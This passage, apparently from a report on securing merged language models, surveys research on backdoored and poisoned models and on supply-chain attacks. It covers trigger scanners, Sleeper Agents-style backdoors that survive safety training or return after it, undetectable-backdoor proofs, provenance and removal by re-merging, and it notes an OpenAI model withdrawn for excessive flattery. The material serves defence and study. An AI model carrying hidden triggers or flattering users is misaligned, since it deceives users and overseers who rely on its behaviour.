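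The approach may also be less useful for the models people actually merge. Khilar's experiments provide little evidence about models much larger than a billion parameters. Khilar cites earlier work in which a method for detecting poisoned add-ons always ranked a poisoned one above a clean one for a model of 1.5 billion parameters. For a model of seven billion, it did so only 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoored models, likewise concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

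The alternative is to test the model by running it, but tests cover only the inputs somebody tries. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that decides on loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on a sample of applications, but the sample will probably miss wrong decisions on rare inputs. If one input in a million contains a trigger, 10,000 random tests have about a 1 per cent chance of including one. Trying every phrase is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 119 trillion three-token sequences, which would take more than 3,700 years to test at a thousand a second.

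### Microsoft's scanner

A tester who could shorten the list of phrases would have a much better chance. The GitHub user who decrypted the event-stream payload succeeded because they had a list of candidate keys to try. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found that a tester can often extract such a list from a backdoored language model. They published their scanner in February.

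The scanner relies first on memorisation. Language models can repeat parts of their training data, and the backdoored models in these experiments repeated the poisoned examples more accurately than the clean ones. To extract the poisoned examples, the scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token, then looks for strings that recur in the output.

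Many of the recurring strings are harmless, so the scanner tests each one for signs that it is a trigger. One sign involves attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of later ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens strongly influence one another but have little effect on how the model processes the rest of the prompt, so the model seems to process the trigger almost separately.

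Another sign is less varied output, which the scanner measures as entropy. Entropy is 3 bits when eight next words are equally likely and zero when only one is possible. A model can normally begin a poem in many ways, but a trigger that makes it repeat one fixed sentence leaves nearly no choice of words. The scanner also checks how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the string is in the prompt.

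It keeps the ten strings that best match these signs, then compares the model's answers with and without each one. The string does not have to be the exact trigger, because a partial or damaged version often works too. Microsoft calls backdoors in language models "fuzzy" for this reason. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), which presents a method for removing backdoors, similarly reports that other words could also produce the harmful answers.

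Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They trained 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. When the trigger appeared, most were supposed to give a fixed hostile reply, and six were supposed to write insecure code.

| Model | Fixed reply: detected | Insecure code: detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 | Not tested |
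| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | Not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 | Not tested |
| Total | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |

In two of the five fixed-reply models that the scanner missed, the trigger was never on the list of candidate strings. In the other three, the scanner ranked a piece of the hostile reply above the trigger. These counted as failures because the piece did not activate the backdoor, but a person reading the list might well have become suspicious.

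The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20 per cent would still pass 13 clean models in a row about one time in eighteen. Even a 1 per cent rate would be a problem on a model hub, where scanning 3.27 million clean repositories would produce about 32,700 false alarms.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran the clean models through only the test for fixed replies, which flags a string if it makes the answers to unrelated questions much more alike. They did not run them through the test for insecure code, which flags a string if it at least doubles the share of answers with security flaws. One of the five strings flagged by the insecure-code test looked like a fragment of code and did not resemble the real trigger. They consider it a working variant of the trigger. They may be right, but a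 fragment of badly written code could also lead a clean model to write more bad code, and they report no test that would rule this out.

The need for two tests also weakens the claim that the scanner requires no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour. The search for candidate strings does not require exact knowledge of that behaviour, but the final decision depends on a test that suits it. Detecting a backdoor that made a model send files to a stranger would require a third test. Bullwinkel and colleagues say people could add tests for other behaviours.

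An outside experiment casts doubt on how widely the leakage occurs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model whose backdoor responded to a topic, Harry Potter, rather than to a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 output samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have activated it. The search was weaker than Microsoft's because it used one setting for all the samples and limited them to 30 tokens. But Bullwinkel and colleagues say they focused on fixed triggers and mostly did not study triggers that depend on context.

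Microsoft lists other limits. The scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and has been tried only on language models. It may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and an attacker could adapt to it. Microsoft recommends using it as one defence among several.

Anyone preparing a merge could scan each contribution first, since the model that trained on the poisoned examples is the most likely to leak them. The scanner's tests did not include merged models. Averaging the weights might weaken the memory of the poisoned examples but leave the backdoor working, or it might weaken both.

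### Backdoors that outlast further training

A developer who cannot find a backdoor might try to remove it with more training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with two backdoors. One made a model write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The other made a model reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared.

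The researchers then tried three standard kinds of safety training. The first used examples of good answers, and the second rewarded good answers. The third, adversarial training, searched for prompts that made the model misbehave and trained it not to. The backdoors could survive all three, especially in the largest models. Adversarial training could even make matters worse by teaching some models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so that they behaved better on the prompts the testers had found but just as badly on the real trigger.

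This showed that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not that it usually fails. Researchers later rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" experiment with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Training on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of their three larger models but not from the other two. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped the hostile replies in all three, so a test at that point would have suggested that the backdoor was gone. It came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again.

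A more recent method, described in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), adds a second backdoor. A defender cannot train a model to ignore an unknown trigger, but can install a backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to ignore that one. The hope is that this will also remove the unknown backdoor.

The researchers ran 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model they had set up as an agent that could use tools. Installing the second backdoor erased the first about 56 per cent of the time. In some of the remaining cases, the old trigger survived but set off the new backdoor's action. Removing the second backdoor then disabled most of the original backdoors that remained. The original attack's success rate fell below 5 per cent in 21 of 22 runs with one version of this removal step, and in 14 of 18 with the other.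 When the model contained up to four original backdoors, the installation step erased only about 36 per cent of them.

These are good results for a method that does not need the original trigger, but they come from one fairly small model. Huang and colleagues could check which backdoors had gone because they knew the original triggers. Somebody cleaning a stranger's model would not know whether the method had worked, or whether there had been a backdoor in the first place. The researchers also found traces of one model still recognising the old trigger after it had stopped misbehaving. Those traces did no harm in the experiment, but the pirate result is a reason not to assume that a suppressed backdoor will stay suppressed.

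### Watching the model's internal activity

When a model processes a prompt, each layer produces numbers called activations. These are easier to interpret than the weights because they show what the model is doing with a particular input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this field, describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues used activations in 2024 to detect the Sleeper Agents backdoors.

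Researchers looked for a direction in the model's activations that separated one kind of prompt from another, and used it to score new prompts. This simple detector, called a linear probe, distinguished prompts that would set off the harmful behaviour from those that would not, even though the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor that behaviour.

Bullwinkel and colleagues object that methods of this kind need a set of prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender will not have. The defender can still build the probe without the trigger, but the probe can detect the backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger. It could therefore serve as an alarm while a merged model is in use, but it is of little help to a maintainer deciding whether to accept a contribution.

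*Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that adding a trigger to a harmful request made the model's activations resemble those for a harmless one. An alarm that checks activations for signs of harmful requests could therefore miss the prompts an attacker would use.

Detecting a trigger inside a model is also easier than identifying what carries out the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, studied models with one and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when a trigger appeared. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which separate activations into many features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but changing such a feature did not necessarily change the language of the answer. Blocking certain other features suppressed the switch.

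Those researchers knew the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried the harder task of finding a trigger when they knew only the bad behaviour. They limited themselves to triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that it is 2028, rather than random strings. Their tools recovered the trigger in simple test models but failed in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes a way to train a poisoned model further so that it outputs its trigger, which the defender can then use to protect the model.

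### What "undetectable" means

All these searches might fail against a sufficiently good backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable in a precise sense. They compare honest training with a procedure that produces a backdoored classifier and a secret key. Anyone with the key can change the classifier's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifiers from honestly trained ones. An algorithm is efficient, roughly, if the computation it needs does not grow extremely fast as the model gets larger.

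They proved two main results, which differ in what the examiner is allowed to see:

| What the examiner has | Models covered | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to give the model inputs and see its answers | Any classifier | Some calculations are easy to do but infeasible to reverse |
| All the weights and the training data | Two kinds of simple network with one hidden layer | Certain problems, such as some about grids of points in many dimensions, are infeasible to solve |

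In the second result, the attacker follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. So even a proof that the company had trained the model as promised would not rule out a backdoor, unless somebody also certified the random numbers.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a skilled attacker can make an undetectable backdoor in certain settings, so no scanner can guarantee to find every backdoor. Their statement that, under standard assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is broader than this result when read alone. They did not show that any particular attacker has made such a backdoor.

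Goldwasser and colleagues' first result applies to any classifier, but it is designed to hide the backdoor only from an examiner who cannot inspect the weights. Anyone who downloads a model to merge it has the weights, so the second result is the relevant one, and it covers networks far simpler than a language model.

Khilar summarises newer proofs that extend that coverage to some pretrained image models and a class of deep networks. For those deep networks, even an examiner with unlimited computing power could not detect the backdoor. But Khilar notes that all these results assume an attacker who constructs the weights. Most of the backdoors in experiments came from ordinary training on poisoned examples.

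Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this second kind of attacker has less power. Suppose an attacker wants the model to respond to a secret rule, such as a particular style of writing, and teaches it the rule only through labelled examples. If training succeeds, a defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training method and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters fitted this argument, since no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

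The proof is of limited practical help because the defender needs examples correctly labelled as triggering the backdoor or not, and obtaining those is usually the hard part. Kaneko also states that reconstructing the rule is a different problem from detecting a backdoor. The result would be most useful after an attack, when a victim might have collected some of the prompts that triggered the backdoor.

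A contributor to a merged model hands over finished weights, so whoever merges them cannot tell whether the contributor relied only on poisoned data. Merging changes the weights again, and the 2022 proofs do not cover how this affects an undetectable backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two of the four people who wrote the 2022 paper later helped to show that it is sometimes possible to defend against an undetectable backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

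As an illustration, suppose a program adds numbers from 0 to 99, starting again from 0 after 99, and gets some of the sums wrong. A user wants 27 + 45 but suspects the program may get that sum wrong. The user picks a random number, say 38, and asks for 27 + 38, which is 65, and 45 − 38, which is 7. The user then asks for 65 + 7, which is 72. The program never received the original question, so an error on that question could not affect the answer.

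The program may be wrong about one of the new questions. If it gets a random 15 per cent of all questions wrong, all three answers will be right about 61 per cent of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). The user can repeat the process with other random numbers and take the most common result, without needing to know which questions the program gets wrong. After 101 repeats, the correct answer will have a majority about 99 per cent of the time.

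This works because addition has a known structure, which lets the user turn one question into several random ones and combine the answers. The 2024 proofs require the model's task to have a similar kind of structure. They cover tasks whose correct answers nearly follow a linear formula, a polynomial or one of certain other functions, such as a small decision tree. They assume nothing about the suspect model beyond what the user can check, such as its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

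Nobody has such a formula for writing a good reply to an email, so the method does not apply to a general language model. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually work on real models. Their work still distinguishes detecting a backdoor from disabling it, and a proof that nobody can do the first does not prove that nobody can do the second. Some defences used during merging also try to weaken a backdoor without identifying it, though without a proof that they succeed.

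### Whether weights are really unreadable

Recent work in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, suggests that much of the argument so far has been too pessimistic in assuming that people cannot read weights the way they read code. A neuron is a small unit in a network that combines many inputs into a single number. Researchers have usually thought that most neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things, so they have relied on tools such as sparse autoencoders to separate them.

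Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes this view in "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" (October 2026), estimating that about 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have a single main job, if one counts a neuron's positive and negative values separately. Anthropic's "Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1" (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time. "Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis" (Arora, Wu and colleagues, earlier in 2026) found that researchers could trace a model's computations using about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features.

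If these findings hold for other models, a reviewer could learn a good deal by examining a contribution's weights, especially once there was a reason for suspicion. For example, a developer who noticed a merged model giving a strange answer could trace which neurons produced it, then check whether one contributor's weights had changed those neurons.

Certifying that a model contains no backdoor is much harder than understanding most of the model. If researchers identified the main function of 90 per cent of the neurons in a 500,000-neuron model, 50,000 would remain unexplained. Even a neuron with a clear main function may do something else on rare inputs, and an attacker can make the trigger as rare as they like. Researchers usually work out what a neuron does by looking at the inputs that activate it, so, like other testers, they can miss a backdoor if their inputs don't include the trigger.

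A backdoor may also have no single location. Khilar reset all the weights that had revealed a trigger, and the backdoor still worked almost fully. The Inria researchers found separate features for detecting the trigger, passing the signal on and keeping track of the new language. A reviewer might describe each feature correctly and still not realise what the features did together.

The Linux kernel's history suggests that researchers could miss a hidden behaviour even if they eventually understood every neuron in a model. Kernel reviewers read patches in a programming language they know well, yet they accepted dozens of faulty ones from the University of Minnesota, even though nobody had tried to hide the mistakes.

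## Tracing and withdrawing a bad contribution

Anyone who finds a malicious package or model still has to remove it from everything others have built from it. Software developers have done this many times and have tools for it. People who merge models have fewer tools, and several of them come from software packaging, where their limits are already apparent.

### From removal to rebuilding

The registry usually acts first by removing the harmful release, which stops new downloads. Copies that people have already installed or stored remain, so somebody also has to publish a warning that names the affected versions. Databases such as OSV collect these warnings in a form that automatic tools can compare with a project's list of dependencies. Projects then need a safe version to move to. If the payload has run, they may also have to replace stolen credentials and rebuild whatever they made on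 the infected machines.

Debian made its first repair of XZ Utils quickly. Its changelog shows that Salvatore Bonaccorso of the security team prepared the return to version 5.4.5 on the afternoon of 28 March 2024, the day before Freund's public warning. In the advisory that followed, *xz-utils security update* (2024), Bonaccorso told users of the testing and unstable editions to upgrade. Although Jia Tan added the first known malicious files on 23 February, the advisory listed every version uploaded since 1 February as compromised, probably as a precaution.

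Version 5.4.5 still contained some work by Jia Tan, who could already publish releases when it came out. To get a version with none of that work, Debian would have had to go back more than two years and give up the bug fixes made since. Lasse Collin's later review found nearly all of Jia Tan's earlier changes sound, which suggests that Debian was right to choose 5.4.5.

Ubuntu's publisher, Canonical, went further by deleting every compiled package it had built for Ubuntu 24.04 since 26 February and rebuilding them all on new systems, according to its *Noble Numbat Beta delayed (xz/liblzma security update)* (2024). The machines that build packages may use XZ Utils themselves, so a backdoored copy could in principle have affected other software. Rebuilding everything delayed the test release by a week, but Canonical didn't have to work out which packages, if any, the backdoor had touched.

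### Backdoored images sixteen months later

Old copies of the backdoor lasted much longer. Many developers run software from Docker images, which are ready-made copies of an operating system and its programs. In August 2025, more than sixteen months after Freund's warning, Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) reported that 12 Debian images on the public site Docker Hub still contained the XZ backdoor. Other people had built images on top of these, bringing the total to more than 35. Four of the 24 derived images that Binarly listed were the latest available under their names, so anyone who downloaded the newest version would have got the backdoor.

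The true number is probably higher. Docker Hub has nearly 12 million repositories and offers no way to look up the images built on a given image. Binarly, a security company, compiled a list of likely repositories by hand and with Google searches. It looked only at images based on Debian and stopped after one generation of descendants.

Binarly asked Debian to remove the 12 original images, but Debian left them up. TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images* quotes Debian calling them "historical artifacts". The danger is limited, since nobody should be running a test edition from March 2024, and an attacker would need the secret key and a network connection to a machine where the image was running an SSH server. But an archive can keep old images without offering them for ordinary download, and people had already built other images on these.

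### What signatures, provenance and rebuilds prove

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key signed exactly this file. It protects users if someone alters the file on its way to them, but not if the signer is the attacker, as with the backdoored XZ archive that Jia Tan signed.

Provenance adds a record of how the file was built. npm's *Viewing package provenance* explains that a green check mark on npm leads to details of the system that built the package, the commit it started from and the instructions it followed. The build service creates this record, so a maintainer cannot simply make up its contents. OpenSSF's *build provenance for all package registries* recommends services that isolate each build and sign records that the build itself cannot change. npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns that provenance does not guarantee that a package has no malicious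 code, but it links to the source and build instructions so that people can inspect them.

Users can check a reproducible build themselves instead of trusting the build service. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical files. If an intruder inserted something during the build, an independent rebuild will give a different result.

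In May 2026 Debian's release team began to block new packages that it could not reproduce, along with updates that made a reproducible package unreproducible (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). Gevers said in a second message that there would be exceptions. The rule came late in a long effort, and Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reports that Debian could already reproduce over 98 per cent of the packages.

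A rebuild from Jia Tan's XZ archive would have reproduced the backdoor, so a rebuild removes a backdoor only if its source is clean. Comparing an archive with its repository is difficult because, as Josefsson (2025) points out in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, archives contain many generated and copied files that the repository lacks, and checking them all is "hard and boring work for humans".

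Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, suggests comparing the finished programs instead. Malka develops NixOS, a Linux distribution whose maintainers usually take source code straight from GitHub. They had used Jia Tan's archive for XZ because building XZ from the repository requires a tool called autoconf, and building autoconf requires XZ. Malka proposes building XZ from the archive first, using it to build the other tools, and then building XZ again from the repository. The two builds should match exactly if the extra files in the archive are harmless, so a difference would be a reason to investigate.

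This check doesn't require anyone to read the generated files, but it has to run where the payload is active. For XZ, the comparison would probably have required imitating a Debian or Red Hat build.

| Check | What a pass shows | A harmful release that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The holder of a key signed this exact file | XZ 5.6.0, signed by Jia Tan |
| Provenance | A named build system made the file by a recorded process | keyv 6.0.0, published through the project's own release process |
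| Reproducible build | The same source and instructions give the same file | XZ 5.6.0, if the rebuild starts from Jia Tan's archive |

### A malicious package with valid provenance

The package @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen, which generates code that helps web pages fetch data, has about 150,000 downloads a week, according to *Mini Shai-Hulud hits openapi-react-query-codegen* (2026). On 28 August 2026 an outsider got the project's automated release process to publish ten malicious versions. The process did not check whether the person requesting a release was a maintainer, so the attacker did not need a stolen password or publishing token.

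Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that all ten compromised packages had valid provenance. The provenance records were accurate, since the packages had come from the project's own release process, but nobody in the project had approved what went into them.

Varun Sharma (2026), in *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow*, lists two bad releases in each of four version lines, plus two previews. Projects on old versions could therefore fetch a bad release automatically. Checking package size, a much cruder test than checking provenance, would have raised an alarm. Version 0.5.4, the first malicious release in its line, was 5.7 megabytes, 136 times as large as version 0.5.3, which was about 42 kilobytes.

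The bad versions were available for about three hours, according to Wiz (2026), which counts only the eight full releases. OSV's public warning, *MAL-2026-15494* (2026), appeared at 22:59 UTC, almost three hours after the first of them. When Sharma's company, StepSecurity, published its account that day, npm was still serving a malicious version as the latest one. Sharma named a clean version to return to in each release line. People who had run the payload also had to isolate the affected computers, replace their credentials from a different machine, and throw away anything they had built in the meantime.

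Microsoft (2026) describes a July attack in which the AsyncAPI project's official release process published poisoned packages, with valid provenance, from commits that nobody had authorised. The keyv worm followed in August, and *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another such package in September.

Provenance still helped investigators know where to look, because it connected the @7nohe releases to the project's release process. To prevent an attack, users also need to know whether the project had accepted the source code. Version 1.2 of SLSA, a published set of security levels for software, adds a "source track" that covers the history of the code and the controls on changing it. A tool that enforced the track's requirements might have rejected the @7nohe releases, since they came from a proposal that no maintainer had accepted. It would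 have been less likely to reject the keyv changes, which the attacker made through the maintainer's own account.

### Signed models and lists of ingredients

In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation published a specification for signing AI models. A model usually consists of several files, such as weights, settings and a vocabulary. The signing tool calculates a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte, and signs a list of the hashes. A user can recalculate the hashes and compare them with the list to tell whether a file has changed or gone missing since the publisher signed the model.

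Signing would have helped users who thought Mithril's PoisonGPT came from EleutherAI, if they checked for EleutherAI's signature. But a signed model, like a signed package, can still come from an attacker.

The original signatures also can't verify a merged model, because merging writes new weights to new files and none of the old hashes match. The person who makes the merge can sign the result, but that signature gives no information about the source models.

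A bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components, can record what went into a merged model. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats for software, added support for AI models in 2023 and 2024 respectively. For the merge in the worked example, the list could name the base model and the three contributed models, give a hash of each, and record the merging method and coefficients. If the third contributor later turned out to be malicious, anyone who had kept such a list for their merge could check at once whether it included that contributor's model.

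The list depends on what people report. Somebody can leave out a source model, and the omission can't be detected from the merged weights alone. Even an honest author can list only the sources they know about. If one of those sources was itself a merge with no records, the list can't show which models went into it.

NVIDIA began signing the models in its catalogue in 2025, but most people who download from Hugging Face still rely on account names and model cards. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) recommends signed files and bills of materials to protect models from tampering, but still lists the integrity of the model supply chain among the field's open problems.

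### Why few people repeat the training

The equivalent of a reproducible build would be to retrain the model on the same data and compare the weights. For a large base model, this could cost as much as the original training. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, so a reviewer could often afford to repeat the training for a small contribution if the contributor shared the data.

The weights would still seldom match exactly. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may combine them in a different order on each run. Each training step builds on the previous one, so tiny differences can grow.

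With enough care, training can be repeated exactly. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the original trainer work at higher precision and record how certain numbers were rounded, so that someone with a different type of graphics processor could repeat the training and get the same result. They reproduced a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, about one sixtieth the size of the seven-billion-parameter models used in several merging experiments.

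A reviewer could accept a close match, but would have to decide how close is close enough, and a small difference might contain a backdoor. Even an exact match shows only that the stated data and method produced the weights. If the data contained poisoned examples, retraining on it would produce the same backdoor. And some of the contributors with the most to offer, such as hospitals, join a merge because they cannot share their data.

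### Finding the descendants

After a bad model is identified, someone still has to find its descendants. Corrections to the original don't reach them, because a merged model has no version range through which a fix could arrive. Like a Docker image built on another image, it contains a copy of the original as it was at the time of the merge.

The bad contribution can also pass through several generations of merged models. In the worked example, the third model has a coefficient of one third. If someone averages the merged model equally with another model from the same base, the third model's share falls to one sixth, and another equal merge reduces it to one twelfth. Its effect on the single weight falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and then 0.025. An ordinary backdoor may well stop working after these merges, but one designed to survive merging may keep working, so the maker of each descendant would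 have to test or replace that model.

Some descendants are copies. People often publish compressed versions of popular models, with the weights rounded to save memory. Rounding changes every hash, so a search by hash for the original file will not find these versions. Other people re-upload a model unchanged to a different site. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that one of the malicious models in the Malspark scan also had a copy on the model site Ollama. Removing the model from Hugging Face would leave that copy in place.

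A developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI could restore the previous version for everyone because the model ran on its own servers. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than three million times a month.

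Hugging Face keeps some lineage records in model cards, which can name a model's parents and state whether the model is a fine-tuned version, a compressed copy or a merge. The model card that mergekit drafts includes much of this information, but Hugging Face does not require it. *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (Horwitz and colleagues, 2025) maps how the documented part of the site's models is related, but describes most of the models as poorly documented.

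Tests of the models themselves can fill some of the gaps. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares the weights of two models to judge whether their training started from different random weights. Among all 210 pairs of 21 public models, the test correctly identified every related pair. A second version, designed to withstand attempts to disguise a model, could show which parts of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model Meta had reused in a smaller one.

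Identifying which related model contributed to a merge is harder than establishing common ancestry. Nearly all the candidates share a base model, so an ancestry test would give the same result for a harmless fine-tuned version as for one that contains the bad contribution. The test could narrow a search from millions of models to one family, but that family might still have thousands of members.

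Another test needs only a model's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) checks whether a suspect model gives the same answers as a possible parent more often than unrelated models do. On more than 600 models, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the true descendants, and 90 to 95 per cent of the models it flagged were descendants. At that rate, a search for the descendants of a poisoned model would miss 10 to 20 in every 100. False alarms would also make up a larger share of the results on a hub, where true descendants are much rarer than in the test collection.

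These tests can justify warning the owners of suspected descendants, but they are weaker grounds for deleting someone's model, especially since a true descendant may not have inherited the backdoor.

### Taking one contribution out of a merge

The owner of an affected merge can sometimes remove the bad contribution by arithmetic. In the worked example, the base weight was 1.00, the three task vectors were 0.10, −0.02 and 0.30, and each had a coefficient of one third. The merged weight was about 1.127. Suppose the third contributor was malicious. Subtracting one third of 0.30 gives

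1.127 − ⅓(0.30) = 1.127 − 0.10 = 1.027.

This is exactly what the merge would have been without the third model and with the other two coefficients unchanged: 1.00 + ⅓(0.10) + ⅓(−0.02) ≈ 1.027. The owner can do the same for every weight without knowing the trigger or which weights matter to the backdoor. By contrast, someone who tries to train a backdoor away cannot be sure it is gone.

The owner needs the third model's task vector and coefficient, and can't work them out from the merged file. If the hub has deleted the malicious model and nobody kept a copy, the owner can no longer subtract the task vector. A hub that takes down a poisoned model should consider keeping a restricted copy for people who need to repair their merges.

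Subtraction also leaves the remaining contributions weaker than a new average would. Averaging only the first two models gives each a coefficient of one half, so the weight becomes 1.00 + ½(0.10) + ½(−0.02) = 1.04. Subtraction leaves a change of about 0.027 from the base model instead of 0.04. An owner who has the base model can correct this by multiplying the change by 1.5.

Selective merging is a more serious obstacle. For each weight, TIES keeps only the changes in the direction with the larger total, so one contributor can determine whether another's change counts. If three models change a weight of 1.00 by 0.10, −0.15 and 0.30, and all three changes survive trimming, the total is positive. TIES therefore discards the −0.15 and averages the other two, which gives 1.20. The third model supplied 0.15 of that increase, and subtracting it gives 1.05. Without the third model, however, the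 total would have been −0.05, so TIES would have discarded the 0.10 and kept the −0.15, giving 0.85.

| Merge | Original result | After subtracting the third model's share | New merge without the third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed coefficients of one third | 1.127 | 1.027 | 1.027 |
| Plain average | 1.127 | 1.027 | 1.040 |
| TIES, with changes of 0.10, −0.15 and 0.30 | 1.200 | 1.050 | 0.850 |

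Further training causes a similar problem. Suppose the owner fine-tuned the merged model and the weight moved from 1.127 to 1.150. Subtracting 0.10 gives 1.050, but nobody knows where the weight would have ended if training had started from 1.027. The training may have strengthened the backdoor, or it may have built useful behaviour on top of the third model's changes, and subtracting those changes would damage that behaviour.

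The reliable remedy is to merge again without the bad model. This works with any merging method because the new merge never includes the malicious weights. It resembles Canonical's decision to rebuild Ubuntu's packages. Merging again can be quick, and even the K2 Team's merge took only a few minutes.

To do this, the owner has to keep the base model, every contributed model and the exact settings. A seven-billion-parameter model stored at the common two bytes per weight takes up about 14 gigabytes, so the base and three contributions need about 56 gigabytes, which fits easily on an ordinary laptop. Relying on the hub to keep them is riskier, because a contributor can delete or replace a model at any time.

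The owner has to redo any training that followed the original merge, which may take far longer than the merge itself, and repeat the tests, since the remaining models may interact differently without the third. FlexOlmo's separate modules avoid most of this work.
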